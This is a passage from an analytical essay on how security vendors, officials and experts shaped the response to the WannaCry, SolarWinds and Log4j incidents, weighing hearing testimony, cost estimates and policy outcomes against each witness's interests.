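Laboratory tests provided better evidence because they showed why XP had mostly escaped. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) describes how the firm infected one machine on a test network and watched the others. A Windows 7 computer became infected after several attempts. One version of XP did not become infected, and another sometimes crashed. The firm then installed on each machine the backdoor, or secret entry point, that WannaCry uses to deliver its payload. Windows 7 was infected again, while the XP computers kept crashing and restarting without becoming infected. Someone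 could still infect an XP machine by running the program on it by hand, but the worm could not reliably do so over a network.

The National Audit Office reached the same conclusion about the NHS in October. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7 without the March patch. XP ran on about 5 percent of the NHS's computers and equipment, and Windows 7 on more than 90 percent. The auditors got this breakdown from NHS Digital, which had told trusts to install the patch, so the finding reflected well on it. But Kaspersky and Kryptos Logic had used different evidence and had no stake in NHS Digital's reputation, so the finding is fairly reliable.

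Microsoft may have contributed to the mistake late on 12 May, when it sensibly gave everyone a patch for XP that it had until then reserved for corporate customers who paid for "custom support". Computerworld admitted that it and many other publications had taken the release as a sign that XP machines were spreading the attack. Raiu thought Microsoft was worried that someone would adapt the tool to work on XP.

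One NHS worker told Wheeler and Alderdice that colleagues had taken XP computers away from staff and rebuilt them one by one, because everyone believed at the time that XP was the danger. The work had some long-term value, since XP did contain the flaw, but in those first days an unpatched Windows 7 machine was far more likely to be infected with WannaCry.

Other bad advice was more harmful because it removed the kill switch's protection. Some organisations blocked the kill-switch address because they had heard that it belonged to the attackers, and an NHS directive to disconnect from the internet had the same effect. Many of the responders interviewed had relied on Twitter for guidance, and they found the accounts of Hutchins and another British researcher, Kevin Beaumont, most useful. Hutchins worked for a company that sold security services, but his advice was better than much of what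 hospitals got from official sources.

### Congress and the secret flaws

Two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on WannaCry on 15 June 2017. The transcript, *Bolstering the Government's Cybersecurity* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2017), lists four witnesses, none of them from Microsoft or the NSA. Salim Neino ran Kryptos Logic, and Hugh Thompson was chief technology officer of the antivirus company Symantec. Charles Romine came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal security guidance, and Gregory Touhill was a former federal security chief who was teaching at Carnegie Mellon University.

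Neino told the members that WannaCry might have affected 1 to 2 million systems before the kill switch took effect, many more than the usual estimate of 200,000. Two members had already repeated that range in their opening statements, and one of them attributed it to "experts". That range is hard to reconcile with Kryptos Logic's own estimate, in an article from May, that WannaCry had disrupted "a few hundred thousand" systems before the kill switch and reached another 2 to 3 million afterwards without locking them. The firm operated the kill switch, so a larger outbreak made its work look more important.

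Representative Gary Palmer did challenge the number, asking why fewer than 500 victims seemed to have paid if there were so many infections. Neino replied that his firm's data were accurate and that payments were a poor guide to the number of infections because many experts had advised against paying. His point about payments was reasonable, but nobody asked about the earlier estimate.

Palmer also used the Windows 7 finding, which was correct, to argue that the leak from the intelligence agencies, not outdated machines, was the main cause. He said that the NSA's tool had become public in January, before any patch existed, which would have left users defenceless. Wheeler and Alderdice date its publication to April, a month after the patch, so his defence of the victims was mistaken.

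The measures that members promoted at the hearing fail the first part of the four-part test of influence. On 1 March the committee approved a bill on security audits of federal agencies, and on 11 May, the day before the outbreak, President Trump ordered agencies to use NIST's security framework. Neino proposed something more distinctive, a scale like the one for earthquakes that would rank cyber incidents and trigger compulsory repairs after the worst. Neither measure, as members described it, included anything similar.

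There is a better case that Smith's complaint about stockpiling influenced policy. On 17 May, three days after his post, Senators Brian Schatz and Ron Johnson introduced the PATCH Act. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would have established in law a board of officials to decide whether the government should disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. On 15 November the White House published the rules of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, its existing process for such decisions. The rules favoured disclosure but let agencies keep a flaw when they could show an overriding need for it in intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

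Both measures came after Smith's post and dealt with the problem he had described. But Smith's distinctive demand was that governments report flaws to vendors, and both the bill and the published rules let officials continue to keep some secret. There is also no clear documented link between his post and either text. A strong rival explanation is that the measures grew out of earlier efforts. The White House had published some of its criteria in 2014, after a dispute over another flaw, and in 2016 two former White House officials, Ari Schwartz and Robert Knake, proposed making the process permanent and its principles public. WannaCry probably made their proposal more urgent, and Microsoft's campaign may have helped.

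### What the NHS bought

The NHS's first response came too early for outside commentators to have influenced it. On 12 May, the day of the attack, officials told hospitals and other providers to confirm by midnight that they had installed the patch. NHS England later asked every trust's board to ensure that the trust had acted on all 39 security alerts issued between March and May. These checks fit the view that slow patching was to blame, but officials had been advising the NHS to patch since March.

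Funding came more slowly. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) describes £61 million of spending on local systems in the 2017/18 financial year. The department had planned £21 million in October 2017, added £25 million in February 2018 and found another £15 million in unspent funds. It then agreed a further £150 million over three years, partly for a national security centre that IBM had a three-year contract to help run.

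These totals cannot show whose explanation prevailed, and the department had earlier reasons to act. In July 2016, two official reviews warned it that cyberattacks could cut off access to patient records and recommended moving off old operating systems. The department did not publish a formal response until July 2017, two months after the attack. This looks much more like an incident speeding up an old recommendation than vendors inventing a new one.

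Some individual purchases were closer to what vendors had been advertising. One ambulance trust received £260,000 and spent part of it on "anti-ransomware" and "anti-exploit" tools, the kind of protection that Sophos had promoted after the outbreak. The department did not name the supplier or explain the choice, so there is no documented link between the promotion and the purchase.

The agreements with Microsoft come closest to passing the test. In June 2017 the department signed a "Custom Support Agreement", Microsoft's name for its paid programme of patches for retired products. This fitted the belief that Windows XP was to blame, which Kaspersky had contradicted weeks earlier. A larger deal followed in April 2018 for Windows 10 licences and Advanced Threat Protection, a monitoring service that Smith had mentioned in his post two days after the attack. By October 2018 more than 130 local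 organisations had the service.

Hospitals could have stopped WannaCry by installing a free patch on Windows 7, so buying Windows 10 addressed old software more than slow patching. The purchase was still reasonable, because the NSA's tool reportedly did not work on Windows 10 and Microsoft was due to end normal support for Windows 7 in January 2020. That deadline and the 2016 reviews explain the upgrade at least as well as the commentary does. The government had also previously arranged temporary help with old equipment, which lasted until April 2015. The contracts prove that Microsoft dealt directly with the department as a supplier negotiating a sale, but not that Smith's public argument persuaded anyone.

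In May 2018 the department gained more authority over trusts that neglected their security, which addressed the weakness the auditors had found. These new legal powers have an even clearer rival explanation, because they came from regulations that implemented a European Union directive of 2016, the year before the attack.

### Two estimates of the cost

In October 2018 the department estimated that WannaCry had cost the NHS £92 million. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used a different measure, the value of lost hospital activity, and put it at £5.9 million.

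| | Health department | Ghafur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lost patient care | £19 million | £5.9 million |
| IT work during the attack | £0.5 million | Not counted |
| IT work afterwards | £72 million | Not counted |
| Total | £92 million, after rounding | £5.9 million |
| Care covered | NHS services, including GPs | Hospital care at infected trusts |
| Basis for lost care | Assumption that 1 percent of a week's care was disrupted | Hospital records |

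Ghafur and colleagues compared infected trusts with uninfected ones during the week of the attack, using other days between April and June 2017 as a baseline. Infected trusts had about 6 percent fewer admissions and 50 percent more outpatient cancellations. Using standard NHS rates, the researchers valued the difference at £5.9 million (95 percent confidence interval £3.6 million to £8.2 million): £4 million for admissions, £1.3 million for cancelled outpatient appointments and £0.6 million for emergency departments. They found no significant difference in deaths in emergency departments, though they called mortality a crude measure of harm.

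The fair comparison for lost care is between £5.9 million and £19 million. The £5.9 million estimate is based on better evidence but omits GP practices and the 46 trusts that had disruption without a reported infection. The £19 million estimate covers more of the NHS but depends on the 1 percent assumption.

IT work accounts for £72 million of the £92 million. The department had only "a few anecdotal reports" of what individual organisations had spent, so it assumed an amount of work for each based on its size and how badly it was disrupted. The true figure could be well above or below that, though it was certainly not zero. Barts Health, a large London trust, put its own loss at about £4.8 million, including lost income and the cost of hiring specialists. That is nearly as much as the £5.9 million Ghafur and colleagues estimated for all the infected trusts, so their total is a poor guide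 to the full cost.

Neither published estimate can have prompted the first round of spending. NHS England had earlier said it would not compile a report on the costs, according to Digital Health (2018). By the time the department produced its £92 million figure, it had already invested the £61 million and agreed the next £150 million.

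## SolarWinds: an unstoppable attacker or preventable weaknesses

WannaCry hit organisations that had not installed an update, whereas the SolarWinds campaign hit organisations that had. SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, which administrators use to monitor their networks. Intruders, almost certainly from Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, got into the company's systems and tampered with its build process, the last step in turning code into a finished product. Customers then received the intruders' code inside a genuine update from a supplier they trusted.

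The intruders patiently tested their method with harmless code in October 2019 before distributing the real implant between March and June 2020. About 18,000 customers downloaded it. On each network, the implant stayed inactive for 11 days, then checked for nearly 50 security products, shut down any it found, and contacted its operators over the internet. The intruders followed up at only about a hundred companies and nine federal agencies, where they stole login credentials and used them to read email and documents.

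### A vendor reports its own breach

FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, described how his company found the implant at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). Investigators had run out of other leads when they turned to an Orion server, the first machine that showed signs of the intrusion. The Orion update contained 18,000 files, and the team had to take apart more than a million lines of low-level code to find the implant. No government agency had found it in the nine months since the first infected update.

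Attackers stole some of the hacking tools FireEye uses to test customers' defences, which was embarrassing for a security company to admit. Its lawyers had advised that it had no legal duty to disclose the breach when it did. The disclosure went against FireEye's own interests, and other companies could easily check it by looking for the same code in the same update.

FireEye gained from its candour. Senators praised the company repeatedly, and Mandia reminded them that responding to breaches was its business. But when Senator Susan Collins suggested that the government would probably still not know about the campaign without FireEye, he replied that he thought somebody would have uncovered it over time.

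The SolarWinds case is among the strongest arguments for listening to interested experts. If officials had ignored FireEye because it sold security, they would have left the intruders inside nine agencies. But FireEye being right about the intrusion does not settle whether it was also right about how hard the attack was to resist.

### What the witnesses agreed on

Three other executives testified with Mandia on 23 February 2021. Sudhakar Ramakrishna had become chief executive of SolarWinds in January. Brad Smith was president of Microsoft, which had installed the infected update and ran the email service from which the intruders stole. George Kurtz ran CrowdStrike, a security company that SolarWinds had hired to investigate.

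SolarWinds, FireEye, Microsoft and CrowdStrike all described an exceptionally skilled state attacker, and each had an interest in doing so. That description made SolarWinds look less careless, excused FireEye and Microsoft for installing the update, and helped FireEye, Microsoft and CrowdStrike sell protection. In Krishna and Morgan's model, experts who are biased in the same direction do not correct one another, and none of these four companies corrected the others on this point.

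Mandia said openly that one benefit of the government publicly blaming a foreign state for a breach is that it "takes the wind out of the sails" of the lawsuits that follow. He also thought it unreasonable to expect small and medium-sized companies to defend themselves against the SVR.

Smith estimated at the hearing that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack. When Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked how he knew, he explained that Microsoft had estimated the number of intrusions and the work behind each, then asked its own security staff how many people that would take. Others whom Microsoft consulted had not said the figure was wrong. It is a guess based on two other guesses and supports little more than the conclusion that many people were involved. Yet Senator Ben Sasse then asked whether this was arguably the largest planned cyberattack ever, and Smith said he had seen nothing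 larger.

Other evidence of the attackers' skill was stronger. They used different internet addresses for each victim and removed traces that might have identified their tools. FireEye compared what was left with 17 years of case records and found no match. Kurtz would not confirm that Russia was responsible, even though the government had said the attackers were likely Russian and the other security executives largely agreed. His caution makes his praise of the attackers' methods somewhat more credible.

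But even a skilled attacker can depend on a victim's mistakes, and nobody at the hearing could say how the intruders had first entered SolarWinds. Ramakrishna's investigators were still considering about three explanations. Without knowing which was right, the witnesses could not show that the first break-in had been unpreventable.

Much of the campaign also relied on more ordinary methods than the infected update. Senators quoted an estimate that about 30 percent of victims did not use SolarWinds software. Mandia said the most common other way in was through passwords, including ones staff had reused and thieves had stolen from other websites. In the written testimony *Strengthening the Nation's Cybersecurity*, Smith (2021) called the attack "simultaneously sophisticated and ordinary". Most of the government victims Microsoft had dealt with lacked basic protections, such as a second login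 step and limits on what each account could reach.

Smith also wanted investigators to examine other companies' cloud services. This would have drawn attention to Microsoft's competitors. The intruders had used the servers of one of them, Amazon, which had declined to testify. It was still a sensible request, because Microsoft could see the intruders only when they reached its own cloud.

### The firewall question

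Senator Ron Wyden challenged the witnesses' shared account of the attack. The implant was harmless until it contacted its operators, and Orion did not need the internet to work. The Internal Revenue Service had installed Orion on a server without an internet connection, so the intruders could not use the implant there. Wyden asked whether the witnesses accepted long-standing federal advice to configure firewalls, which filter traffic in and out of a network, to block every connection an organisation does not need.

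Only Ramakrishna said yes. His answer was correct, but it also shifted some responsibility from SolarWinds to customers who had left Orion connected to the internet. Mandia and Smith, whose companies had installed the update, said it depended. Kurtz, whose company sells software that monitors individual computers, said firewalls help but are only a "speed bump".

Mandia argued that FireEye staged more than 600 practice break-ins a year and no firewall had ever stopped one. That is good evidence about firewalls in general, but Wyden was complaining about one program that did not need internet access. Senator Richard Burr then accused Wyden of implying that firewalls would solve the whole problem, though Wyden had asked only whether they offered "a measure of protection". The committee's chairman, Mark Warner, agreed with Burr that a firewall alone could not keep out such an attacker, but did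 not think this excused poor basic security.

After the hearing, Wyden's office sent similar questions to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies defend their networks, according to CyberScoop. In a letter of 3 June, CISA (2021) agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections "would have neutralized the malware". It had seen networks where such blocking stopped the intruders from getting any further. This is stronger evidence than anything the four executives offered, because it concerns organisations that received the same implant and stopped it. CISA also had little incentive to say so, since it oversees security at the agencies that had not taken this precaution.

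CISA added that some agencies might need outgoing connections and that blocking them would not stop every kind of intrusion. For example, it would not have prevented the use of a stolen password. Satter (2021), in *SolarWinds hackers could have been waylaid by simple countermeasure*, noted that the admission came as the government was preparing to spend billions on cybersecurity.

In the letter, CISA also argued for some of that spending. Its own system, EINSTEIN, inspects traffic at the edge of agency networks and had missed the intrusion, so CISA wanted tools that monitored the computers inside. But it wrote that commercial tools designed to spot unfamiliar attacks had also missed the intrusion. It knew of no agency or company whose system for detecting unusual network behaviour would have caught it.

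CrowdStrike's evidence for its own approach was weaker than it sounded. Kurtz (2021) reported in *Testimony on Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threats* that a machine-learning model the company had shipped in September 2019 could recognise Sunspot, the tool that planted the implant in Orion. CrowdStrike established this only after investigators had found Sunspot. SolarWinds had not been a customer, so nobody knows whether the model would have flagged Sunspot in time or whether anyone would have acted on the alert.

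Wyden also had a policy goal. He began by warning that talk of formidable hackers leads to "privacy-violating laws" and billions in extra spending, and pointing to a cheap precaution strengthened his case against both. CISA's observations show that he was right on the narrow factual question.

### The warning inside Microsoft

The intruders' second step involved Active Directory Federation Services, a Microsoft product that lets staff sign in once to use both their office network and cloud services. It issues a digitally signed pass, called a SAML token. Someone who steals the signing key can forge passes for any employee and bypass any second login check. Security researchers call this technique Golden SAML.

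At the hearing, Kurtz blamed "architectural limitations" in Microsoft's product. Kurtz's company, CrowdStrike, competes with Microsoft, so here the witnesses' interests conflicted and the senators heard an objection. Smith responded that SAML was an industry standard and that the intruders had forged tokens in only 15 percent of the cases Microsoft had found, and only after gaining powerful access by other means.

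Senator Marco Rubio asked what Microsoft had done about the problem since 2017. Smith mentioned efforts to move customers to a newer standard, then listed five precautions and said that any organisation that took all five would probably have suffered almost no damage. The first was to move the login service to the cloud, and for two others he recommended Microsoft products, Intune and Defender. Microsoft therefore also argued that the damage was preventable, but it blamed customers and promoted its own products as the remedy.

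In June 2024 ProPublica published the account of Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft security specialist. Harris had found the weakness after investigating a break-in at a technology company in 2016, and said he spent years urging Microsoft to warn customers. He proposed that customers turn off the single sign-on feature until Microsoft had a permanent fix. By his account, a product manager objected that a warning would alert attackers, inconvenience federal employees who logged in with smart cards, and endanger Microsoft's bid for a huge Pentagon cloud contract.

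Harris left Microsoft for CrowdStrike in August 2020, so the two most prominent critics of Microsoft's design, Harris and Kurtz, worked for the same company. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected critics. But Harris's account does not depend on CrowdStrike, because three former colleagues remembered his complaints, and a New York Police Department official confirmed that he had warned the force, which dealt with the weakness. Microsoft did not dispute the findings, and after the attack it gave customers the advice Harris had proposed three years earlier.

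The evidence that Microsoft put sales before security is weaker, because it rests largely on Harris's memory of private conversations. Microsoft told ProPublica that its assessment had matched the industry consensus, and a competitor's experience partly supports this. When the security firm CyberArk described Golden SAML to a private group of researchers in 2017, most of them asked what the big deal was. CyberArk published its findings anyway, and they were right, although it also used them to promote its own product.

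Fixing the weakness would have limited the damage for some victims but would not have kept the intruders out. Fifteen percent of the 60 victims known to Microsoft is nine organisations. Microsoft's count leaves out victims it could not see, so the true number may be higher.

Microsoft responded differently to a later breach, in which Chinese hackers read senior US officials' email. The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated that breach and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Smith then told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised, according to Microsoft (2024). The board never reviewed SolarWinds, and senators had no such report when they questioned Smith in 2021.

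### What the president's order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (White House, 2021), on 12 May 2021, eleven weeks after the Senate hearing. The table covers six of its measures. Zero trust means checking every request for access, even from someone already inside the network. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program, and an attestation is a supplier's signed statement that it follows secure practices.

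| Measure | Who had urged it | Who sold it | Planned before the incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero trust | Smith, Kurtz | Microsoft, CrowdStrike and many others | Yes. The standards institute NIST issued guidance in August 2020 |
| Monitoring of individual computers | Kurtz, CISA | CrowdStrike, FireEye, Microsoft | Partly. A federal monitoring programme existed |
| Move to the cloud | Smith | Microsoft, Amazon, Google | Yes. Federal policy since 2011 |
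| Better logs of network activity | Smith | Microsoft and log-analysis firms | Partly. Guidance existed, but the central rules were new |
| SBOMs | Commerce Department officials | Makers of code-scanning tools | Yes. A Commerce Department project began in 2018 |
| Supplier attestations | Smith urged secure-development rules, though not attestations | Auditors and testing firms | Partly. NIST had published the practices in 2020 |

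Most of these measures existed before the incident, as Kingdon's theory would predict. The order's wording often shows this, as when it told agencies to "update existing agency plans" for cloud technology and to follow zero-trust steps that NIST had already outlined. The executives' testimony may have helped get these ideas onto the list, but it did not originate them.

Computer monitoring is harder to judge. Kurtz had told senators that threat hunting, the active search for intruders, was among the most urgent federal needs. The order required agencies to adopt hunting and "endpoint detection and response", the industry's name for a type of product CrowdStrike sells. That meets the first three parts of the test of influence, but the rival explanation is strong. As Kurtz noted, Congress had already given CISA new hunting powers on the advice of an official commission, and CISA wanted the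 tools for its own reasons.

Smith's argument for the cloud had a weakness. He told senators that every attack Microsoft had seen began on a customer's own premises, and that moving to the cloud would make intruders easier to spot. But Microsoft found its 60 victims because the intruders went on to its cloud email service, where much of the valuable data was. Moving only email to the cloud does not remove the danger if intruders can get in with a forged pass from an office server. Smith conceded that the cloud was "not a panacea", and he recommended moving the login system as well, which would have helped more.

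SBOMs fitted the incident least well. Customers generally knew they ran Orion, and an ordinary list of its components would not have included code that intruders secretly added during the build. The order addressed that problem elsewhere by calling for separate build environments and code integrity checks. Ramakrishna had described similar work at SolarWinds, which was starting to build its software on parallel systems and compare the results. Kurtz had also urged companies to protect their development systems.

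Attestations fit poorly with a simple account in which vendors write the rules, because they impose work on software suppliers, including Microsoft. Large suppliers with established procedures could do this work more easily than small ones. Smith pointed out that Microsoft already required its engineers to keep an inventory of outside components.

The clearest sign of a witness's influence is in a part of the order that had little to do with sales. Smith had complained that Microsoft's federal contracts barred it from telling one agency that intruders had breached another, so it had to ask each victim to pass on the news. Section 2 of the order said that contract terms might limit such sharing and started a process to rewrite them, so that suppliers would report incidents to both the affected agency and CISA. Smith's complaint was specific, public and made before the order, which is good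 evidence that it had an effect. It is not conclusive, because officials who dealt with the same contracts could have noticed the problem themselves.

The order left out some of the advice from the hearing. It did not require the redesign of Microsoft's login system that Kurtz had hoped for, and it mentioned neither his preferred next generation of monitoring products nor firewalls. Its closest provision requested guidance on "network segmentation, and proper configuration" for critical software. The remedy that had been shown to work against this implant required no new product, which may be why so few people promoted it. CISA gave another reason, that it would be impractical to dictate specific settings to agencies with different needs.

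After the order was issued, sellers used it in their marketing. Carahsoft, which resells technology to the government, published a sheet titled *Executive Order 14028 Improving the Nation’s Cybersecurity* (2025) as part of a marketing series called "Technology by Policy".

### Who received the money

Congress gave CISA $650 million in the pandemic relief act of March 2021, two months before the order. CISA told Wyden it would use the money to speed up the move from guarding the edge of networks to monitoring the computers inside them.

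That March, Reuters reported that Microsoft could receive more than $150 million, nearly a quarter of the total, under a draft plan for secure cloud services. Some legislators objected to paying a company whose products the intruders had exploited. The plan made practical sense because agencies already used Microsoft's email and needed to secure it. It also meant that a supplier could earn more from the government after a failure involving its own product, because replacing that product would have been slow and expensive.

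Microsoft kept its most detailed records of email activity for customers with premium licences, so an agency with a cheaper licence could find it harder to tell what an intruder had read. After the attack, Microsoft developed an efficient way to detect the effects of forged tokens, but ProPublica found that it was available only through Sentinel, a paid add-on. Smith's advice that agencies deploy "strong detection tools and logging" was good, but his company charged extra for such products. Microsoft agreed to provide more logs without charge in July 2023, after the Chinese breach and pressure from officials.

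In 2021 Microsoft promised the White House $150 million in technical help and offered agencies free security upgrades for a limited period. A second ProPublica investigation, in November 2024, quoted former employees who said the company expected agencies to keep the upgrades and start paying, since switching to a competitor would be costly. Microsoft said it had been answering an urgent request from the administration. Both accounts can be true, because the upgrades gave agencies protection they lacked and also made Microsoft harder to replace.

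This evidence suggests that the breach did Microsoft little lasting commercial harm, but it does not show that the company profited from the breach overall. Microsoft's share price rose 106 percent between December 2020 and June 2024, though ProPublica attributed the rise largely to cloud computing and artificial intelligence.

### Loss estimates from $90 million to $100 billion

In January 2021 the news service Roll Call reported that cleaning up after the attack could cost American companies and agencies as much as $100 billion. The same month BitSight, which sells security ratings, and Kovrr, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses at $90 million, less than a thousandth of that amount.

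The two estimates measure different things. The smaller one covers what insurers might pay, mainly for investigating and responding to the breach. It leaves out federal agencies, which generally do not buy such insurance, and work that companies pay for themselves. It also leaves out the value of stolen secrets, which may have been the greatest loss and which nobody can price.

The $100 billion estimate is hard to believe as a clean-up bill. It comes to about $5.6 million for each of the 18,000 customers that downloaded the update, though the intruders ignored the great majority of them. Divided among only the hundred or so companies and nine agencies where the intruders followed up, it comes to roughly $900 million each. The $90 million estimate of insured losses comes to about $0.9 million for each of the hundred companies, a plausible price for an investigation. The true cost was probably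 well above $90 million, but the published evidence falls far short of supporting $100 billion.

### Attestations and the SEC case

The government took until 2024 to publish the form on which suppliers would attest to their practices. In January 2025, in his last week in office, Biden signed another order, which the White House said was aimed at "improving accountability for software and cloud service providers". It would have made suppliers send CISA evidence to back up their attestations. In June, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Trump, 2025) amended that order to remove the new attestation requirements. In January 2026 the White House budget office also withdrew the older government-wide requirement and left each agency to decide whether to ask for attestations.

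Executive Order 14028 remained in force, along with much of the cloud, zero-trust and monitoring work it had started. The attestation requirement, which placed the heaviest new duty on software suppliers, was the least durable part. Stone's theory would predict this, since a remedy does better when it takes little from anyone powerful. The change of president is at least as good an explanation, because the new administration regarded the attestations as paperwork that did little for security.

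The attempt to hold SolarWinds itself responsible ended similarly. Days after the Senate hearing, House Oversight Committee Democrats (2021) released a 23-page presentation by a former SolarWinds employee, Ian Thornton-Trump, to support their call for corporate accountability. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. It alleged they had described the company's security as much better than they knew it was.

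A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, including the claims about what SolarWinds said after the attack. The judge let the SEC pursue its claim that a statement on the company's website had misled investors before the attack. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether that statement was fraudulent.

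## Log4j: unpaid maintainers, corporate users and forecasts of disaster

Log4j is a free component that programmers build into their own software to keep a log of events such as logins and errors. It is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change its code. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a US charity. SolarWinds knew which customers had downloaded its infected update, but nobody had a list of who used Log4j.

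According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), programmers downloaded Log4j 28.6 million times between August and November 2021, and almost 7,000 other open-source projects depended on it. Companies built those projects into products, which other companies built into larger products, so a hospital could run Log4j inside software it had bought without having heard of it.

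The flaw, known as Log4Shell, came from a feature that an outside contributor proposed in July 2013 and the maintainers accepted. If a log message contained a certain short code, Log4j would fetch something from a computer named in the message, which could be one an attacker controlled. Programs often log whatever outsiders type, such as a username, so an attacker could enter the code in an ordinary text field and have Log4j fetch and run the attacker's program. Minecraft players did this to one another by pasting a line into the game's chat.

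An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the flaw on 24 November 2021. Log4j's maintainers write their code in public, so anyone could see the fix before they released it. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a picture of a working attack. The board suspected the company had worked out the flaw from the unreleased fix, but could not confirm it. Apache released the fix on 10 December, earlier than planned, and three more followed by the end of the month as researchers found related flaws. Each software supplier then had to update its products, and each customer had to install the updates.

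### The predictions of December 2021

Some of the most dramatic claims came from companies that sell products to find or block such flaws. Amit Yoran, chief executive of Tenable, whose software scans networks for weaknesses, told reporters that Log4Shell was the biggest and most critical flaw of the past ten years and might be the worst since modern computing began, according to the NZ Herald. Tenable's chief technology officer, Renaud Deraison, called it a "Fukushima moment" for the industry, as CRN's *Log4j Exploit Is ‘A Fukushima Moment’ For Cybersecurity* reported. Joe Sullivan of Cloudflare, which filters attacks on websites, said he could hardly think of a company that was not at risk.

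Mynewsdesk's *Critical Vulnerability in Apache Log4J. This affects you*, a notice from the security firm Orange Cyberdefense, also suggested that the flaw might be the worst of the decade and perhaps of modern cyber security. Yoran said almost the same thing, but unless each firm had separate evidence, the two statements together are little better evidence than one alone.

Officials were nearly as alarmed. Jen Easterly, the director of CISA, told industry leaders on 13 December that the flaw was among the most serious she had seen in her career, "if not the most serious", CyberScoop reported. Her colleague Jay Gazlay estimated that the flaw affected hundreds of millions of devices. CISA had no product to sell, but it wanted companies to act quickly and would have taken much of the blame if it had played down a flaw that turned out to be disastrous.

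Some commentary was calmer. Asecuritysite's *Log4j* (2021) warned against hype and argued that the flaw was nowhere near as bad as Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that exposed passwords and encryption keys. OODA Loop's *Log4Shell Update from CISA Director Easterly and DHS CISA JCDC Company Updates* reports that Eric Goldstein, another senior CISA official, told a press conference that the agency had seen widespread scanning and some hidden cryptocurrency mining, but no confirmed break-ins at federal agencies and no destructive attacks. Goldstein's statement deserves extra weight because it weakened the sense of urgency his own agency was trying to create.

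Most of the alarming claims were about the flaw itself, and they have held up well. NIST analysts gave it the maximum severity score of 10 because an attack was easy and required no password. Tenable also forecast severe damage, which does not always follow from a severe flaw. In *One in 10 Assets Assessed Are Vulnerable to Log4Shell*, published shortly before Christmas, the company expected new waves of attack within a month, with damage that "may be impossible to stop by then". It rated the potential harm well above that of EternalBlue, the stolen NSA tool behind WannaCry.

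Tenable also had data few others had. Its scans had found the flaw on about 10 percent of the machines and applications examined, and 30 percent of organisations had not yet started looking for it. The page that reports these figures also invites readers to request a product demonstration.

### What had happened by July 2022

The review board interviewed or requested information from nearly 80 organisations and individuals, and published its findings seven months after the alarm. It had not learned of any significant attack using Log4j, let alone one comparable to WannaCry, which had disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. It found that, "somewhat surprisingly", attackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted.

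Attackers used the flaw in several ransomware cases that one security company investigated between January and March 2022, and another company, Check Point, saw state-sponsored hackers exploiting it. Counts of attempted attacks are a poor guide to the damage. Cloudflare recorded 400 attempts a second at one point, but another company traced many of the early attempts to security vendors and researchers testing for the flaw, which inflated the counts.

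The board also openly acknowledged how little anyone knew. Most victims did not have to report break-ins, many organisations did not record which flaw an attacker had used, and vendors could supply only anecdotes. Palo Alto Networks, Sonatype and VMware either declined the board's requests or never answered. VMware's absence mattered because attackers had been targeting one of its products, Horizon, since January.

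Some serious attacks did occur. Belgium's defence ministry announced in December 2021 that attackers had used the flaw against its network. In November 2022, four months after the board's report, CISA and the FBI disclosed that Iranian state-sponsored hackers had entered a US federal agency's network that February through an unpatched Horizon server. These attacks were far smaller than those forecast, but they show that a finding of "no known significant attacks" does not rule out attacks that are undiscovered or undisclosed.

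The response was expensive even without a disaster. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on it, roughly a year's work for 16 people. Organisations told the board that the effort delayed other work, including repairs to other flaws. The board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to survive for a decade or longer. It was still among the flaws that attackers used most in May 2023, according to IBM's *What is the Log4j vulnerability?*

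### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

The forecasts may have been inflated, or they may have frightened people into making the repairs that kept the damage small. Disaster researchers call the second possibility the preparedness paradox, in which a successful precaution makes it seem there was never any danger. Both explanations predict few serious attacks, so the mild outcome alone can't show which is right, though other measurements could.

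| Measurement | If the danger was inflated | If the warnings prevented harm |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at exposed organisations that did not patch | Few | Many |
| Attacks on unpatched decoy computers | Attackers rarely get in or do much damage | Attackers often get in and do serious damage |
| Patching speed | Makes little difference to the damage | Organisations that patched late suffer much more |
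| Damage over time | Low throughout | High at first, then falling as patches spread |

Tenable's own figures allow a rough version of the first comparison. If 30 percent of organisations had not started looking by 21 December and Tenable's forecast was right, many of them should have been in serious trouble by late January. The board found no sign of this, which counts against the forecast, or at least its timing.

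The evidence is not conclusive. Tenable could see only the scans its own software ran, so some of the 30 percent may have used other tools. Others may have been safe because a supplier had updated their software or a cloud company was blocking the attack. Some may have had break-ins they never noticed or reported.

Some evidence suggests that organisations responded unusually fast. Cisco, which makes network equipment and software, released patches for its vulnerable products within two weeks. After Heartbleed, it had needed 50 days just to list the affected products. Cisco's head of security, Brad Arkin, supplied these figures, which make his company look good, but customers could check the release dates. The figures are evidence that suppliers moved quickly, but they don't measure how much harm this prevented.

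Attackers may also have found the flaw harder to use than the experts expected. Products use Log4j in different ways, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. In that case the forecasts were honest mistakes, and understandable ones, because neglecting a single server can lead to enormous damage. In 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax failed to fix a known flaw in another Apache product, and intruders took the personal data of about 147 million Americans.

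Patching was right under any of these explanations, because the flaw was real and easy to attack. It is much less clear how much other security work organisations should have postponed to do it. Answering that would require the break-in records that nobody collected.

### Three accounts of the cause

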